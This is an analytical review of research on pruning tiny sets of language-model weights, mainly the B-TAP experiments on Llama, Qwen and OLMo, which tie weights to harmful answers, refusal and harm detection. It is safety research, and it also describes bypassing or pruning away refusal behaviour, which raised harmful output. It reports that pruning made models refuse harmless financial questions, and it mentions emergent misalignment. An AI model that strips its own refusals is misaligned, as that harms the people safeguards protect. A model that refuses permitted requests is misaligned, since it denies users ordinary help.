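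The experiments that applied B-TAP to other abilities, such as explaining why a request is harmful, used the same p and q so that differences in the number of pruned weights would not confuse the comparison. This is sensible for comparing effects, but the similar sizes of the pruned sets result from this choice and don't show that the abilities depend on similar numbers of weights.

Orgad and colleagues ran two control experiments to test whether the ranking matters. In the first, they pruned randomly chosen weights, matched to the B-TAP set in number and size within every weight matrix. Harmful answers and utility both stayed at their original levels, so the effect depends on which weights are removed, not only how many. In the second, they left the top-ranked weights in place and pruned the next group in the ranking. This also reduced harmful answers, but less than pruning the top group.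 The difference was modest in the Llama model and large in the two Qwen models.

The second control can show that a count based on one set is too low. If two sets share no weights and removing either one weakens the same ability, the intact model uses both, so neither set contains all the weights the ability depends on.

### Choosing neurons

Before B-TAP, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, had tried to remove an ability by deleting whole neurons. They chose computer programming as a stand-in for a risky skill, since it is powerful and easy to test but safe to study. Their method needs no gradients. It records how active each neuron is on text that exercises the skill and on general text, using one of four measures:

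- the share of inputs on which the neuron's activation is above zero,
- the average absolute activation,
- the root mean square of the activation,
- the standard deviation of the activation.

These measures can disagree. For example, one neuron might have activations of 0, 0, 0 and 2 on four inputs, and another 0.5 on all four. The first measure scores the steady neuron four times as high as the other. The average absolute activation is 0.5 for both, and the standard deviation is zero for the steady neuron because its activation never varies.

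A neuron's final score is its importance on the skill divided by its importance on general text, with a small constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Specialised neurons get high scores, but so can neurons that hardly matter. Ignoring the constant, a neuron with an activity of 0.01 on code and 0.001 on general text scores 10, while one with activities of 2 and 1 scores 2. Activity also measures a neuron's effect only indirectly, because a very active neuron may have small output weights and contribute little.

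Pochinkov and Schoots removed all the feed-forward neurons in 50 steps of 2 percent each, recomputing every score on the pruned model after each step. They recomputed the scores because other parts of a model often take over a task when one part is removed. Pruning in steps worked slightly better than removing the same share at once. The choice of scoring measure made little difference for the feed-forward neurons of OPT, a family of models from Meta, but a substantial difference in Galactica, another Meta family.

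Selectivity also depended on the type of component removed. Pochinkov and Schoots measured it as the largest gap, at any step, between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on general text. In OPT-1.3B this gap was 59.6 points for feed-forward neurons and 28.4 for attention neurons, while in Pythia-1.4B the two were almost equal, at 46.2 and 46.6.

This procedure produces a curve instead of a single count. In the largest OPT model, with 6.7 billion weights, accuracy on code fell by about 35 percent when accuracy on general text fell by 5 percent, and by about 80 percent when it fell by 20 percent. The number of neurons that programming "needs" therefore depends on how much general ability the researcher will give up. The step size also limits the count. Each step removes 2 percent of the neurons, which in a model the size of Llama 3 8B is about 9,200 neurons, or 113 million weights. That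 is over a thousand times the 80,000 weights that B-TAP pruned, so the method could not have found a set that small.

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) directly measure the effect of each removal where they can. They zero one neuron, record how much the loss changes on a task they want to keep, restore the neuron, and repeat for the next. They then remove neurons, starting with those whose removal changed the loss least. Because they want to keep a skill and discard everything else, they search for a small sufficient set rather than a destroying set, as in B-TAP.

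Measuring every neuron takes too much computation in large models, so Michaud and colleagues use the straight-line estimate instead. They sum W × ∂L/∂W over all of a neuron's weights and take the absolute value, so opposing contributions can cancel. If A, B and C from the first table were the weights of one neuron, its score would be |−0.2 − 0.1 + 0.3| = 0, and it would be among the first removed.

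Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on several artificial logic tasks, then tried to preserve performance on one task while removing another by pruning according to measured effects. Performance on the task they wanted to keep fell quickly as they pruned. The overlap between the neurons used for the two tasks also varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random starting point. A count of components from such an experiment may therefore not apply to another network with the same design and training data.

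### Why the scores miss redundancy

A model with two weights, a and b, shows the main weakness of scoring components separately. Let the loss be

L = (1 − min(1, a + b))²

The task requires the weights a and b to sum to at least 1, and the loss is 0 whenever they do. At a = b = 1 the sum is 2, so a small change in either weight leaves the loss at 0. Both gradient entries are therefore zero, and so are both scores. Removing either weight alone leaves a sum of 1 and a loss of 0, but removing both raises the loss to 1.

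In this example, measuring the effect of removing each weight separately wrongly makes a and b look unimportant, as the gradient does, because the task still works with either one alone. A method that searches for weights whose removal destroys the task would rank a and b last. A method that tries to preserve the task by discarding only the least important weights would remove both of them first, and the task would fail.

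Recomputing the scores helps only with some methods. Once a is removed, the task depends entirely on b, and measuring the effect of removing b gives the correct result, a loss increase of 1. The gradient score for b is still zero, because the loss is now (1 − b)² for b up to 1, and that curve is flat at its minimum, b = 1. The gradient describes the loss only near that point, but pruning sets b to zero.

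For larger sets, the straight-line estimate of the total effect is the sum of the separate scores. This sum ignores all interactions, where the effect of removing one weight depends on whether another is still there, and 80,000 weights form 3.2 billion pairs that could interact. B-TAP doesn't rely on the sum, because Orgad and colleagues test each pruned model. Errors in the scores therefore can't make a surviving capability look destroyed on their test, but they can lead the researchers to miss a smaller set of weights whose removal destroys the capability, or even the only such set.

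In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) uses a simple additive model to show how far removing components one at a time can understate their importance. Several components contribute to a score, and the model's decision depends on the score's sign. For one input the score is −1. Removing any one component raises it to −0.5, which leaves the decision unchanged. Replacing that component's output with its output on a different input raises the score to 0.5, which changes the decision. An experimenter who only removed components one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Khemais also cites Gong and colleagues (2026), who found in nine models that dormant backup components distort linear importance scores.

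Khemais then measured interactions in real but tiny networks. Five four-layer transformers learned to look up a value in a short list, with a marker showing which of two question formats was in use. Khemais identified the components that handled the difference between formats and removed them in every possible combination, which gave 39 configurations across the five networks. For each configuration, Khemais predicted the output by assuming that each component's contribution could be deleted without affecting the others. The interaction was the largest gap between this prediction and the edited network's actual output.

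The larger the interaction, the less often the simple prediction matched the edited network's actual answer. The rank correlation was −0.83, where −1 would mean a perfectly inverse ordering. Khemais's measure always shows no interaction when only one component is removed, but the correlation was still −0.81 among the 14 new configurations with some interaction. In the first 14 configurations Khemais examined, a clear gap seemed to separate the cases where the prediction worked from those where it failed. The gap disappeared when the test covered all 39 configurations, nine of which broke the rule it had suggested. Large interactions are therefore a warning that separate scores will mislead, but these experiments provide no cutoff below which the scores are safe.

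In one of the five networks, a larger removal also restored an ability that a smaller one had broken. After Khemais deleted part of one attention head, the network gave a particular wrong answer on 93 percent of questions in the first format but still answered 96 percent correctly in the second. When Khemais also deleted part of the feed-forward block in the same layer, the network answered 99.7 percent of first-format questions correctly but gave the wrong answer on 98 percent of second-format questions.

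The previous section linked destroying sets to sufficient sets by assuming that removing components never improves the capability. That assumption fails here, so a destroying set may stop being one when a search adds more weights to it. These networks have a vocabulary of ten tokens, so they can't show how common such reversals are in large language models.

### Zero or average

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, compared zero and mean ablation in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They built the reward models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families and selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on examples of helpful or harmless behaviour. Results varied much more between models with mean ablation, so they used zero ablation throughout.

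Zero ablation's more consistent results make comparisons easier, but they don't make zero the right replacement. Selecting neurons with a high average activation affects how zero and mean ablation compare, because these neurons' averages are furthest from zero. Zeroing them removes a large constant along with any information they carry. Part of the steadier effect that Tanwar and Atanasova saw could come from losing that constant, as happened with the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B. The variability of mean ablation is also a problem for counts, because the number of neurons needed to cross a fixed threshold would vary between models too.

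### Two counts for the same behaviour

The clearest evidence that the count depends on the selection method comes from work on refusal. Orgad and colleagues compared their own selection of weights tied to a model's refusals with one made by an earlier method from Wei and colleagues (2024). The earlier selection was about 2,600 times as large. Removing either set had similar effects on the model's behaviour, although removing the larger one did somewhat more damage to general abilities. If the smaller set was about 0.001 percent of the model, the larger was about 2.6 percent. In an 8-billion-weight model, those shares would be about 80,000 and 200 million weights.

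Orgad and colleagues report an overlap of 0.02 percent between the two sets in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If this is a share of the smaller set, the two sets have almost nothing in common. If it is a share of both sets combined, which is how Orgad and colleagues measure overlap elsewhere, the larger set contains about half of the smaller one. By that measure, the sets differ so much in size that the overlap would be only 0.04 percent even if the larger set contained all of the smaller one. The difference in size is therefore stronger evidence than the overlap. If both sets meet the same threshold, the larger set is at least 2,600 times the size of the smallest set that destroys the capability, and the smaller set may also be larger than necessary.

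Removing the two sets of weights had similar but not identical effects, and a test of refusal alone would not have shown the difference. When Orgad and colleagues asked the models to explain why a request was harmful, models without the smaller set tended to answer the request instead. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct without the larger set wrote fluent but wrong explanations, such as blaming the ambiguity of the phrase "pirate software".

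Standard B-TAP did not properly remove refusal, so Orgad and colleagues changed their approach, and only then found the smaller set. If they had stopped at the standard method, they could have concluded that removing a small set of weights would not eliminate refusal.

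## The experiment that found a small set of weights behind harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues applied B-TAP to three instruction-trained models: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and Qwen2.5 with 14 billion and 32 billion. In 2024, Wei and colleagues had linked less than 3 percent of a model to its safety behaviour, which includes refusing harmful requests. B-TAP found far smaller sets of weights, which support harmful answers rather than refusals. Pruning these weights made all three models much worse at answering harmful requests, although two still scored well above zero on the hardest test.

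### The requests and the test conditions

Orgad and colleagues used 412 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection to score weights, and 100 harmful requests from the same collection to choose p and q. For the final test they used 150 requests from another collection, HEx-PHI, in five categories: adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violation. None of these is specific to biological or chemical weapons, so the test covers only part of what people usually mean by dangerous capabilities.

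The unpruned models normally refuse harmful requests, so a test has to get past the refusals before pruning can make much visible difference. Orgad and colleagues used several conditions of increasing strength to do this. The milder condition discussed below gets past refusals only at the moment the model answers, so a pruned model can still score low by refusing more often. The strongest condition also disables the model's refusal behaviour beforehand. A low score there is better evidence that the model can't produce the answer, because it has largely lost the ability to refuse.

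Orgad and colleagues measured utility using TriviaQA, perplexity on Wikipedia text, tests of instruction-following, and a set of standard reasoning benchmarks that the models answered without examples in the prompt.

### From percentages to counts

Orgad and colleagues report that the pruned sets contain about 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the weights, but they do not give a count for each model. The table converts this range into counts using the models' nominal sizes and compares them with the length of the harmful list that B-TAP selects from.

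| Model | 0.0005% of weights | 0.001% of weights | Weights on the harmful list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40,000 | 80,000 | 320,000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 70,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 160,000 | 320,000 | 224,000 |

B-TAP prunes only weights on the harmful list, so it can't prune more weights than the list contains. For the 32-billion-weight model, this limit is 0.0007 percent of its weights, which is below the top of the published range. The 14-billion-weight model reaches the top of the range only if the harmless list protected none of the weights on its harmful list.

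These numbers are very small for models of this size. In Llama, 80,000 weights is an average of 2,500 per layer, and each layer has about 218 million.

The sets make up similar shares of the models but contain different numbers of weights. If each model lost 0.0005 percent of its weights, the largest model, with 32 billion weights, lost four times as many as the smallest, with 8 billion. If producing harmful answers took a fixed number of weights, the share should have been a quarter as large in the largest model as in the smallest. The experiment can't show whether the share or the number is more stable, because the models come from two families and Orgad and colleagues did not choose p and q to find the smallest set. Anyone comparing models still has to choose one of the two measures, and the result may depend on that choice.

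### How much harmful ability remained

Orgad and colleagues report the largest reduction in the StrongREJECT score they could achieve on the 100 AdvBench requests within a utility budget. A budget of 0.10 allows TriviaQA accuracy to fall by up to ten percentage points. Within that budget, the reduction exceeded 90 percent in all three models, even in the strongest condition. Pruning worked much less well on the HEx-PHI requests, which they had not used to choose the weights or the settings.

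| Model | AdvBench score, unpruned | Largest reduction on AdvBench | AdvBench score that remains | HEx-PHI score, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.79 | 97.0% | about 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.64 | 96.6% | about 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.66 | 91.8% | about 0.05 | 0.46 |

Unpruned Llama scores 0.67 on the HEx-PHI requests, so pruning cut its score there by about 48 percent, compared with 97 percent on AdvBench. If the unpruned Qwen models score about the same on HEx-PHI as on AdvBench, pruning cut the 14-billion-weight model's HEx-PHI score by roughly 80 percent and the 32-billion-weight model's by roughly 30 percent.

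Several things could explain the gap. B-TAP scored the weights using requests from the same collection as the AdvBench requests in the table, so the chosen weights may partly reflect features of that collection. The AdvBench figures also describe the best setting for each budget, and the best of many results on 100 requests will be partly luck. Finally, the models tested on HEx-PHI used different settings, which came from the search described earlier. That search favours TriviaQA accuracy and therefore a lighter intervention. Repeating the HEx-PHI test with the settings that gave the largest reductions on AdvBench would show how much of the gap comes from the settings rather than the requests.

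The effect of pruning also depends on the test condition. In a separate comparison of harm-related abilities under the milder condition, pruning the same weights lowered Llama's score from 0.55 to 0.04. When Orgad and colleagues asked the pruned model directly, without bypassing its refusals, it refused 99 percent of the time, up from 85 percent. So some of the improvement in the milder condition probably comes from additional refusals, which don't help once the test has disabled refusal.

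Orgad and colleagues also tried other families of techniques for getting past refusals. Excluding one that involved further training, they report nine combinations of model and technique. Pruning lowered the average score in all nine, by between 44 percent (Llama under one technique, from 0.425 to 0.239) and more than 99 percent. In one test they translated the requests into nine languages, and the pruned models scored lower in every language. These results are useful evidence that the effect doesn't depend on one way of asking. But the unpruned models scored only between 0.11 and 0.43 in these tests, so there was less harmful ability to remove than in the strongest condition.

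### What "depends on" means when this much remains

On the HEx-PHI test in the strongest condition, removing the set of weights left some of the capability in all three models, so the capability does not depend entirely on those weights.

A destroying set only has to bring the score below a chosen threshold τ. Leaving utility aside, all three pruned sets qualify at a τ of 0.5, the sets for Llama and the 14-billion-weight model qualify at 0.4, only the 14-billion-weight model's set qualifies at 0.2, and none qualify at 0.1. The choice of τ therefore determines whether the experiment supports or contradicts the statement that harmful answers depend on about 80,000 weights in Llama, and nobody has a strong reason to choose one value over another. Orgad and colleagues put the standard error of the 150-request test at roughly 0.05, so small differences between a score and a threshold shouldn't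 count for much.

It is more accurate to say that the weights contribute a certain amount to the score on a particular test. In Llama, they account for about half of the harm score on new requests in the strongest condition. The other half must come from weights that are still in the model, which the count doesn't include. This description holds at any threshold, but it gives up the idea that the capability has a definite size.

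An average score also doesn't show how the remaining ability is distributed. A score of 0.46 could mean that the model gives excellent answers to 46 percent of the requests and useless ones to the rest, or mediocre answers to all of them. Scores were uneven in one of the additional tests, where the unpruned 14-billion-weight model averaged only 0.139. Most of that came from a minority of answers, with 20.9 percent scoring above 0.3. After pruning, 2 percent did. The number of usable answers is a better measure of risk than the average, because a user who can ask repeatedly may need only one.

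### The cost to harmless abilities

Pruning made the models slightly but measurably worse at general tasks. In Llama, TriviaQA accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.64, average accuracy on the reasoning benchmarks fell from 0.63 to 0.58, and perplexity rose from 6.8 to 7.1. In the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, TriviaQA accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.65, the reasoning average fell from 0.66 to 0.62, and perplexity rose from 5.2 to 5.6. The pruned models kept between 92 and 94 percent of their accuracy, and their answers to trivia questions were about as coherent as before. These losses are far smaller than the collapse that follows the removal of a super weight, so the pruned weights aren't a bottleneck for language in general.

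Pruning had a larger side effect that did not show up on the standard benchmarks. Orgad and colleagues wrote a set of harmless questions about financial advice, a subject where models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. Pruning cut the share of these questions that Llama answered at length from 86.4 to 12.1 percent, and raised the share it refused from 2.3 to 70.1 percent. The Qwen models still answered most of the questions but often apologised first, which neither had done before pruning. The 14-billion-weight model apologised in 73 percent of cases and the 32-billion-weight model in 45.9 percent.

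The choice of utility test can change the count because the definition of a destroying set includes a utility threshold. After pruning, Llama loses four points of accuracy on TriviaQA, which would pass a moderately strict threshold, but it fails badly on harmless financial questions. A researcher who included such questions in the utility test would have to prune a different set in Llama, and that set might be larger or smaller, or might not exist.

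### What the control experiments say about a sharp count

The control with random weights, matched to the pruned set in number and size, had almost no effect under any of four test conditions. This was likely because most individual weights in a large model hardly matter. A random choice of 80,000 of Llama's 8 billion weights would include only about three of the 320,000 on the harmful list. Matching for size should raise this number, because larger weights tend to have larger scores, but a random set would still miss nearly all of the list. The comparison shows that the pruned weights differ from typical weights, but not whether they differ from the weights ranked just below them.

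The other control pruned the next-ranked group of weights and kept the top one. If harmful answers depended on a set with a sharp boundary, pruning the weights just outside it should have had the same effect as pruning random weights. But pruning them also reduced harmful answers.

The two groups differed more in stronger tests. In the milder condition, removing one group had a similar effect to removing the other. In the strongest condition, models without the next-ranked group kept much more of their harmful ability than models without the top group. One possible explanation is that removing any one of many sets of weights can push a model towards refusing, so a test that still allows refusals can't distinguish the sets well. If so, the milder condition is a poor basis for counting the weights involved, since several sets of about the same size would appear equally important.

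In Llama, pruning the next-ranked group damaged instruction-following more than pruning the top-ranked group did, and reduced harm slightly less. In the Qwen models, it damaged utility less but also reduced harm much less. Pruning the top-ranked group therefore gave a better trade-off between reducing harm and preserving utility in all three models, as expected if the scores are useful.

These results are consistent with a gradual decline in the weights' contribution to harmful answers down the ranking. If so, a figure like "80,000 weights" reflects where the researchers stopped. If they had stopped at twice that number, the additional weights would also have had an effect, and there would have been equally good reason to include them.

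A graph of the harm score against the number of weights pruned would make it easier to judge whether harmful answers depend on a fairly definite set of weights. A steep fall that then levels off would suggest that they do, whereas a steady slope would suggest there is no such set. Orgad and colleagues plot the harm score against TriviaQA accuracy, which shows how much utility is lost for a given reduction in harm but not how many weights must be pruned to achieve it. Comparing the effect of pruning the top group and the next group together with the effect of pruning each alone would also show whether the two groups add to each other or duplicate each other.

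### Transfer between kinds of harm

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether different kinds of harmful answer use the same weights. They chose which weights to prune using scoring data from one category, such as malware, then tested the pruned model on another, such as hate speech. Some requests fit two categories, for example a request for malware that steals personal data, so they removed scoring examples that overlapped with the test category and checked this by hand.

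Pruning on any one category substantially reduced harmful answers in all the others, in all three models. The weights that B-TAP finds with malware requests are therefore not specific to malware. Counting them does not measure how many weights a model needs to write malicious code, because pruning weights chosen from hate speech, which requires no programming, also makes the model worse at answering malware requests.

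The sets of weights for different harmful categories also overlap. Orgad and colleagues measured this in each layer with the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two sets of 80,000 weights each with 40,000 in common have an index of 40,000 / 120,000, or one third. The index was consistently higher between two harmful categories than between a harmful category and TriviaQA, where it was nearly zero.

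The comparison with TriviaQA is needed because chance is too easy a standard. Two random sets of 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-weight model would share about one weight on average. Almost any two sets chosen by the same formula will share more than that, partly because the formula tends to select large weights whatever the text. The same kind of scoring on TriviaQA selected weights that had almost no overlap with those for the harmful categories, so the formula's tendency to select large weights can't explain the overlap among the harmful categories.

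However, the harmful categories have refusal in common as well as harm. In every category, the scoring data pairs requests that the model would normally refuse with answers from a version that no longer refuses. The shared weights might therefore support something common to all such answers, such as starting to comply with a kind of request the model has learned to refuse. The increase in refusals of harmless financial questions is some evidence for this, and Orgad and colleagues conclude that the pruned weights are closely tied to topics the model has learned to refuse. A useful control would be to score weights on harmless answers to requests that a model has learned to refuse for some arbitrary reason. If pruning those weights also reduced harmful answers, the shared weights would have more to do with refused topics than with harm.

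The paper's title has become more cautious about how much the harm categories share. The machine-learning conferences ICLR and ICML list it as *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Unified Mechanism* and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, respectively. The current version drops "unified" and describes a distinct mechanism shared across harm types. This is an improvement because the transfer results show that the categories share weights, but not that those weights form a single unit. A search by layer found that no narrow band of layers accounts for the pruned weights' effect. The paper also claims that the weights are necessary but not sufficient for harmful answers. Given the scores that remain on HEx-PHI after pruning, this can only mean that the models do substantially worse without them.

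Orgad and colleagues used the same method on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad material, such as risky financial advice, also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Pruning weights identified using such narrow material reduced emergent misalignment, often even when the material covered a different subject from the training data. Pruning the weights behind harmful answers reduced it only occasionally.

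### The effect of training

The pruned sets also depend on the model's training. Orgad and colleagues examined this with OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have released versions from several stages of training. The first three stages are pretraining on large amounts of text, a second round of similar training called midtraining, and an extension that lets the model handle longer texts. The next two are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns to favour better answers over worse ones. The last stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers.

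The table gives the largest reduction in harmful answers at each stage within a utility budget of 0.10. The refusal rates come from the milder condition and include cautionary language, such as a warning that something is illegal, as well as outright refusals. Orgad and colleagues ran the strongest condition only on the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Stage | Reduction, milder condition | Refusal rate before and after pruning | Reduction, strongest condition |
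|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47.1% | 33% → 8% | not tested |
| Midtraining | 54.7% | 45% → 13% | not tested |
| Longer texts | 77.6% | 50% → 50% | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 46% → 96% | 38.5% |
| DPO | 98.0% | 79% → 99% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 87% → 98% | 95.6% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning produces a reduction of 82.4 percent in the milder condition, but most of that comes from an increase in refusals. The refusal rate doubles, and the reduction falls to 38.5 percent when the test disables refusal. After DPO, disabling refusal barely changes the reduction. Orgad and colleagues infer that training separates harmful answers from other abilities in two steps, first adding a refusal mechanism, which pruning can strengthen, and later concentrating the production of harmful answers in weights that harmless tasks hardly use.

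The contrast between the two stages is large at a budget of 0.10, but it depends on the budget. In an earlier version of the paper, Orgad and colleagues set the budget as a share of the model's original accuracy. With a permitted loss of 10 percent, the reductions were 29.2 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 36.6 percent after DPO and 29.3 percent after reinforcement learning, so there was hardly any contrast. With a permitted loss of 20 percent, they were 40.2, 94.0 and 95.6 percent, respectively.

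The two versions probably rest on the same runs, since their figures for DPO and reinforcement learning are almost identical at the larger budgets. OLMo's TriviaQA accuracy after DPO is only 0.44, so a loss of 10 percent is 0.044. The current version reports a reduction of 83.1 percent at a budget of 0.05. If the runs are the same, allowing about half a percentage point more accuracy loss raises the reduction from 36.6 to 83.1 percent. The effect of DPO looks real at moderate budgets, but whether harmful answers count as separable after DPO depends on how much accuracy loss is acceptable.

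Results from other models mostly support the view that safety training matters. In the milder condition, with a budget of 0.10, pruning reduced harmful answers by 57.2 percent in the pretrained version of Llama and by 94.9 percent in the instruction-trained version. Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose developers trained it to follow instructions without explicit safety training, resembles OLMo after supervised fine-tuning. Pruning reduced its harmful answers by 90.4 percent in the milder condition, where its refusal rate rose from 40 to 82 percent, and by 39.7 percent in the strongest condition.

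The Qwen models fit this pattern less well. Pruning reduced harmful answers about as much in the pretrained versions as in the instruction-trained ones. The reductions were 97.2 percent in the pretrained model and 96.3 percent in the instruction-trained model at 14 billion weights, and 95.1 and 94.0 percent at 32 billion. Orgad and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data already contained examples of safety training, since the pretrained models refuse many harmful requests. This is plausible because the pretrained models' refusal rates also rose sharply after pruning. But Orgad and colleagues did not run the strongest condition on pretrained models, so the reductions may be largely due to refusals, as they were in OLMo after supervised fine-tuning.

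The comparison between pretrained and instruction-trained models has another weakness. Pretrained models don't reliably follow instructions, so Orgad and colleagues had to produce the harmful answers for scoring in a different way, which could explain some of the difference between the two kinds of model. The OLMo versions from supervised fine-tuning onwards avoid this problem, but they come from a single sequence of training runs, in which each stage also changed the data and the total amount of training. Orgad and colleagues say a more controlled experiment is needed to establish whether DPO itself causes the separation. Researchers could train copies of one model with DPO, with and without safety examples, and prune each copy in the same way.

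### The effect of model size

Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models were easier to prune selectively. In the instruction-trained model with 1.5 billion weights, Orgad and colleagues could not reduce harmful answers without damaging utility to a similar degree. With 7 billion weights they could, but utility still fell significantly. The models with 14 and 32 billion weights gave the best results.

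One explanation is that a larger model has room to use separate weights for tasks that a small model has to combine. A dangerous ability would then be easier to remove from a larger model. But Orgad and colleagues note that if different kinds of harm share more of their weights in larger models, changing one is more likely to change the others.

The evidence for a trend with model size is weaker than it appears, because it comes from the milder condition, where additional refusals can explain part of the reduction. In that condition, the unpruned 14- and 32-billion-weight models already refuse 87 percent of requests and score only 0.17 and 0.21, so there is little harmful ability left to measure. In the strongest condition on HEx-PHI, the 32-billion-weight model scored 0.46 after pruning and the 14-billion-weight model scored 0.13, the opposite of what a simple trend would predict. Some of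 that difference may come from the choice of p and q. A better test would compare the sizes again with refusal disabled and equal effort put into finding good settings for each.

The small model also shows why a percentage found in one model can't be applied to another. If harmful answers always depended on 0.001 percent of the weights, the 1.5-billion-weight model should contain about 15,000 such weights. But B-TAP found no set of any size that removed harmful answers and left the rest of the model working. The model may have no such set, which is different from having a large one. It can still produce harmful answers, with fewer total weights than the larger models.

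The OLMo-3 results support the same point with model size held constant. The versions before and after DPO have the same design and number of weights, and the harmful requests are identical. In the strongest condition with a budget of 0.10, B-TAP can remove nearly all harmful answers from the later version but little more than a third from the earlier one. The number of weights that B-TAP has to prune is therefore a property of the trained model rather than of the tasks, and it reflects how far that model's training has separated harmful answers from everything else.

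## Whether pruning removes knowledge, skill or the production of an answer

A model that stops giving harmful answers after pruning may have lost the facts, the skill to apply them, or some step that turns both into a written answer. The number of pruned weights means something different in each case. It would indicate how much of the model the hazardous knowledge occupies if those weights held the facts, but not if they only carried out one step in writing the answer.

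### Producing harmful answers and judging harm

Orgad and colleagues compared four abilities: producing a harmful answer, refusing to produce one, explaining why a request is harmful, and detecting that a request is harmful. A second language model graded the explanations from 1 to 5. To test detection, they asked the model to say yes or no to whether a request was harmful, and included harmless counterparts of the harmful requests. The table shows how pruning the weights behind harmful answers affected these abilities in two models.

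| | Llama 8B, before | Llama 8B, after | Qwen 14B, before | Qwen 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-answer score (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Refuses to explain when asked directly | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |
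| Refuses to classify when asked directly | 2% | 18% | 0% | 91% |

After pruning, harmful answers almost disappeared. Both models still correctly judged whether most requests were harmful and gave reasonable explanations, but these abilities also suffered. Qwen's explanations scored 1.1 points lower on a scale that spans only four. Llama labeled nearly a third of harmless requests harmful, so its perfect record on harmful ones partly reflects a tendency to label requests harmful. Averaged over both kinds of request, detection accuracy fell from 98.5 to 84 percent in Llama and from 99.5 to 89 percent in Qwen. A model that labeled every request harmful would score 50 percent.

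The pruned models also rarely show these abilities when asked directly, because they refuse. Orgad and colleagues got past the refusals before taking the measurements in the first four rows, which is the right comparison for finding out what the pruning removed. But the refusals would be a serious defect for a developer who wants a model that can moderate content without producing harmful material.

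Orgad and colleagues found that when pruned models can't refuse, they often write repetitive or meaningless text. A model that had lost only the facts would probably still write fluent instructions with wrong details, so this suggests that the pruning damaged the production of the answer. The evidence is stronger for Qwen, whose coherence score on harmful requests fell from 0.96 to 0.75, than for Llama, whose score fell only from 0.72 to 0.69.

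However, judging harm takes little hazardous knowledge. A person can explain why nerve agents are dangerous without knowing how to make one. These tests therefore show that the models can still judge harm, but not that they still have the technical facts. The utility tests included MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but not WMDP. Running WMDP on the pruned models would be an easy way to check, since an unchanged score would mean the facts had survived. For now, the main evidence that they survive is that further training restores much of the harmful output.

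### How separate the four sets of weights are

Orgad and colleagues also used B-TAP to find weights for the other three abilities. The Jaccard index was below 0.033 for every pair of sets, so two sets of equal size would share at most 6.4 percent of their weights. Two sets of 80,000 would share at most about 5,100 weights, which is far more than the one shared weight expected by chance but a small part of each set.

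To find the refusal weights, Orgad and colleagues scored the weights on harmful answers as before, but took the most positive scores instead of the most negative. No weight can be at both ends of the ranking, so the lack of overlap between this pair of sets is not a finding.

Pruning the refusal weights in Llama cut refusals from 85 to 6 percent and raised the harmful-answer score to 0.73, while pruning the harmful-answer weights raised refusals and lowered the score. Orgad and colleagues call this a double dissociation, a term from neurology for two abilities that can each be lost without the other. A single mechanism that shifts the model between answering and refusing could also produce these results. The better evidence for two mechanisms is that pruning the harmful-answer weights still reduced harmful answers when refusal was already disabled.

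Two abilities can also be connected even when their weights overlap only slightly. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the explanation weights in Llama, the quality of explanations fell from 4.6 to 1.2, but the harmful-answer score also fell to 0.03. Coherence on both tasks dropped to about 0.24, so the model could hardly write about harmful subjects at all, though its trivia accuracy barely changed. In Llama, then, pruning can remove harmful answers and leave explanations intact, but removing explanations also removes harmful answers. In Qwen, pruning the explanation weights instead raised the harmful-answer score from 0.17 to 0.51, possibly because some of those weights also support refusal. The overlap figures don't show these connections because they cover only the top-ranked weights for each ability.

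Orgad and colleagues could not isolate harm detection in Llama, an exception to the general pattern. As they pruned more weights, detection accuracy, trivia accuracy and coherence declined together and eventually collapsed. They conclude that detection in this model is deeply entangled with basic language processing.

The effect of pruning the detection set found in Qwen is hard to interpret. The pruned model answered "no" for almost every request, harmful or harmless. It may have lost its ability to recognize harm, or it may have lost its tendency to say yes. The second possibility is worth testing because the model's average on the reasoning benchmarks, which include yes-or-no questions, fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Asking it yes-or-no questions about harmless subjects would help distinguish the two explanations.

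### Pruning factual recall

Orgad and colleagues also applied B-TAP to factual recall, to test whether it could cut any ability out of a model cleanly. If it could, its success with harmful answers would reveal little about them. They had each model answer 1,000 TriviaQA questions, used those answers to score the weights, and pruned with a range of settings. In all three models, harmful answers fell roughly in proportion to trivia accuracy, whereas removing the weights for harmful answers had lowered trivia accuracy by only a few points.

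This asymmetry makes sense if a harmful answer needs general facts and fluent language, plus something that trivia answers don't need. Pruning that extra part would stop only harmful answers, while pruning the shared parts would affect trivia answers too. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the weights used for factual recall may belong to low-level language circuits. If so, the control may have measured damage to language more than loss of facts. Reporting the models' fluency at each setting would help separate the two effects.

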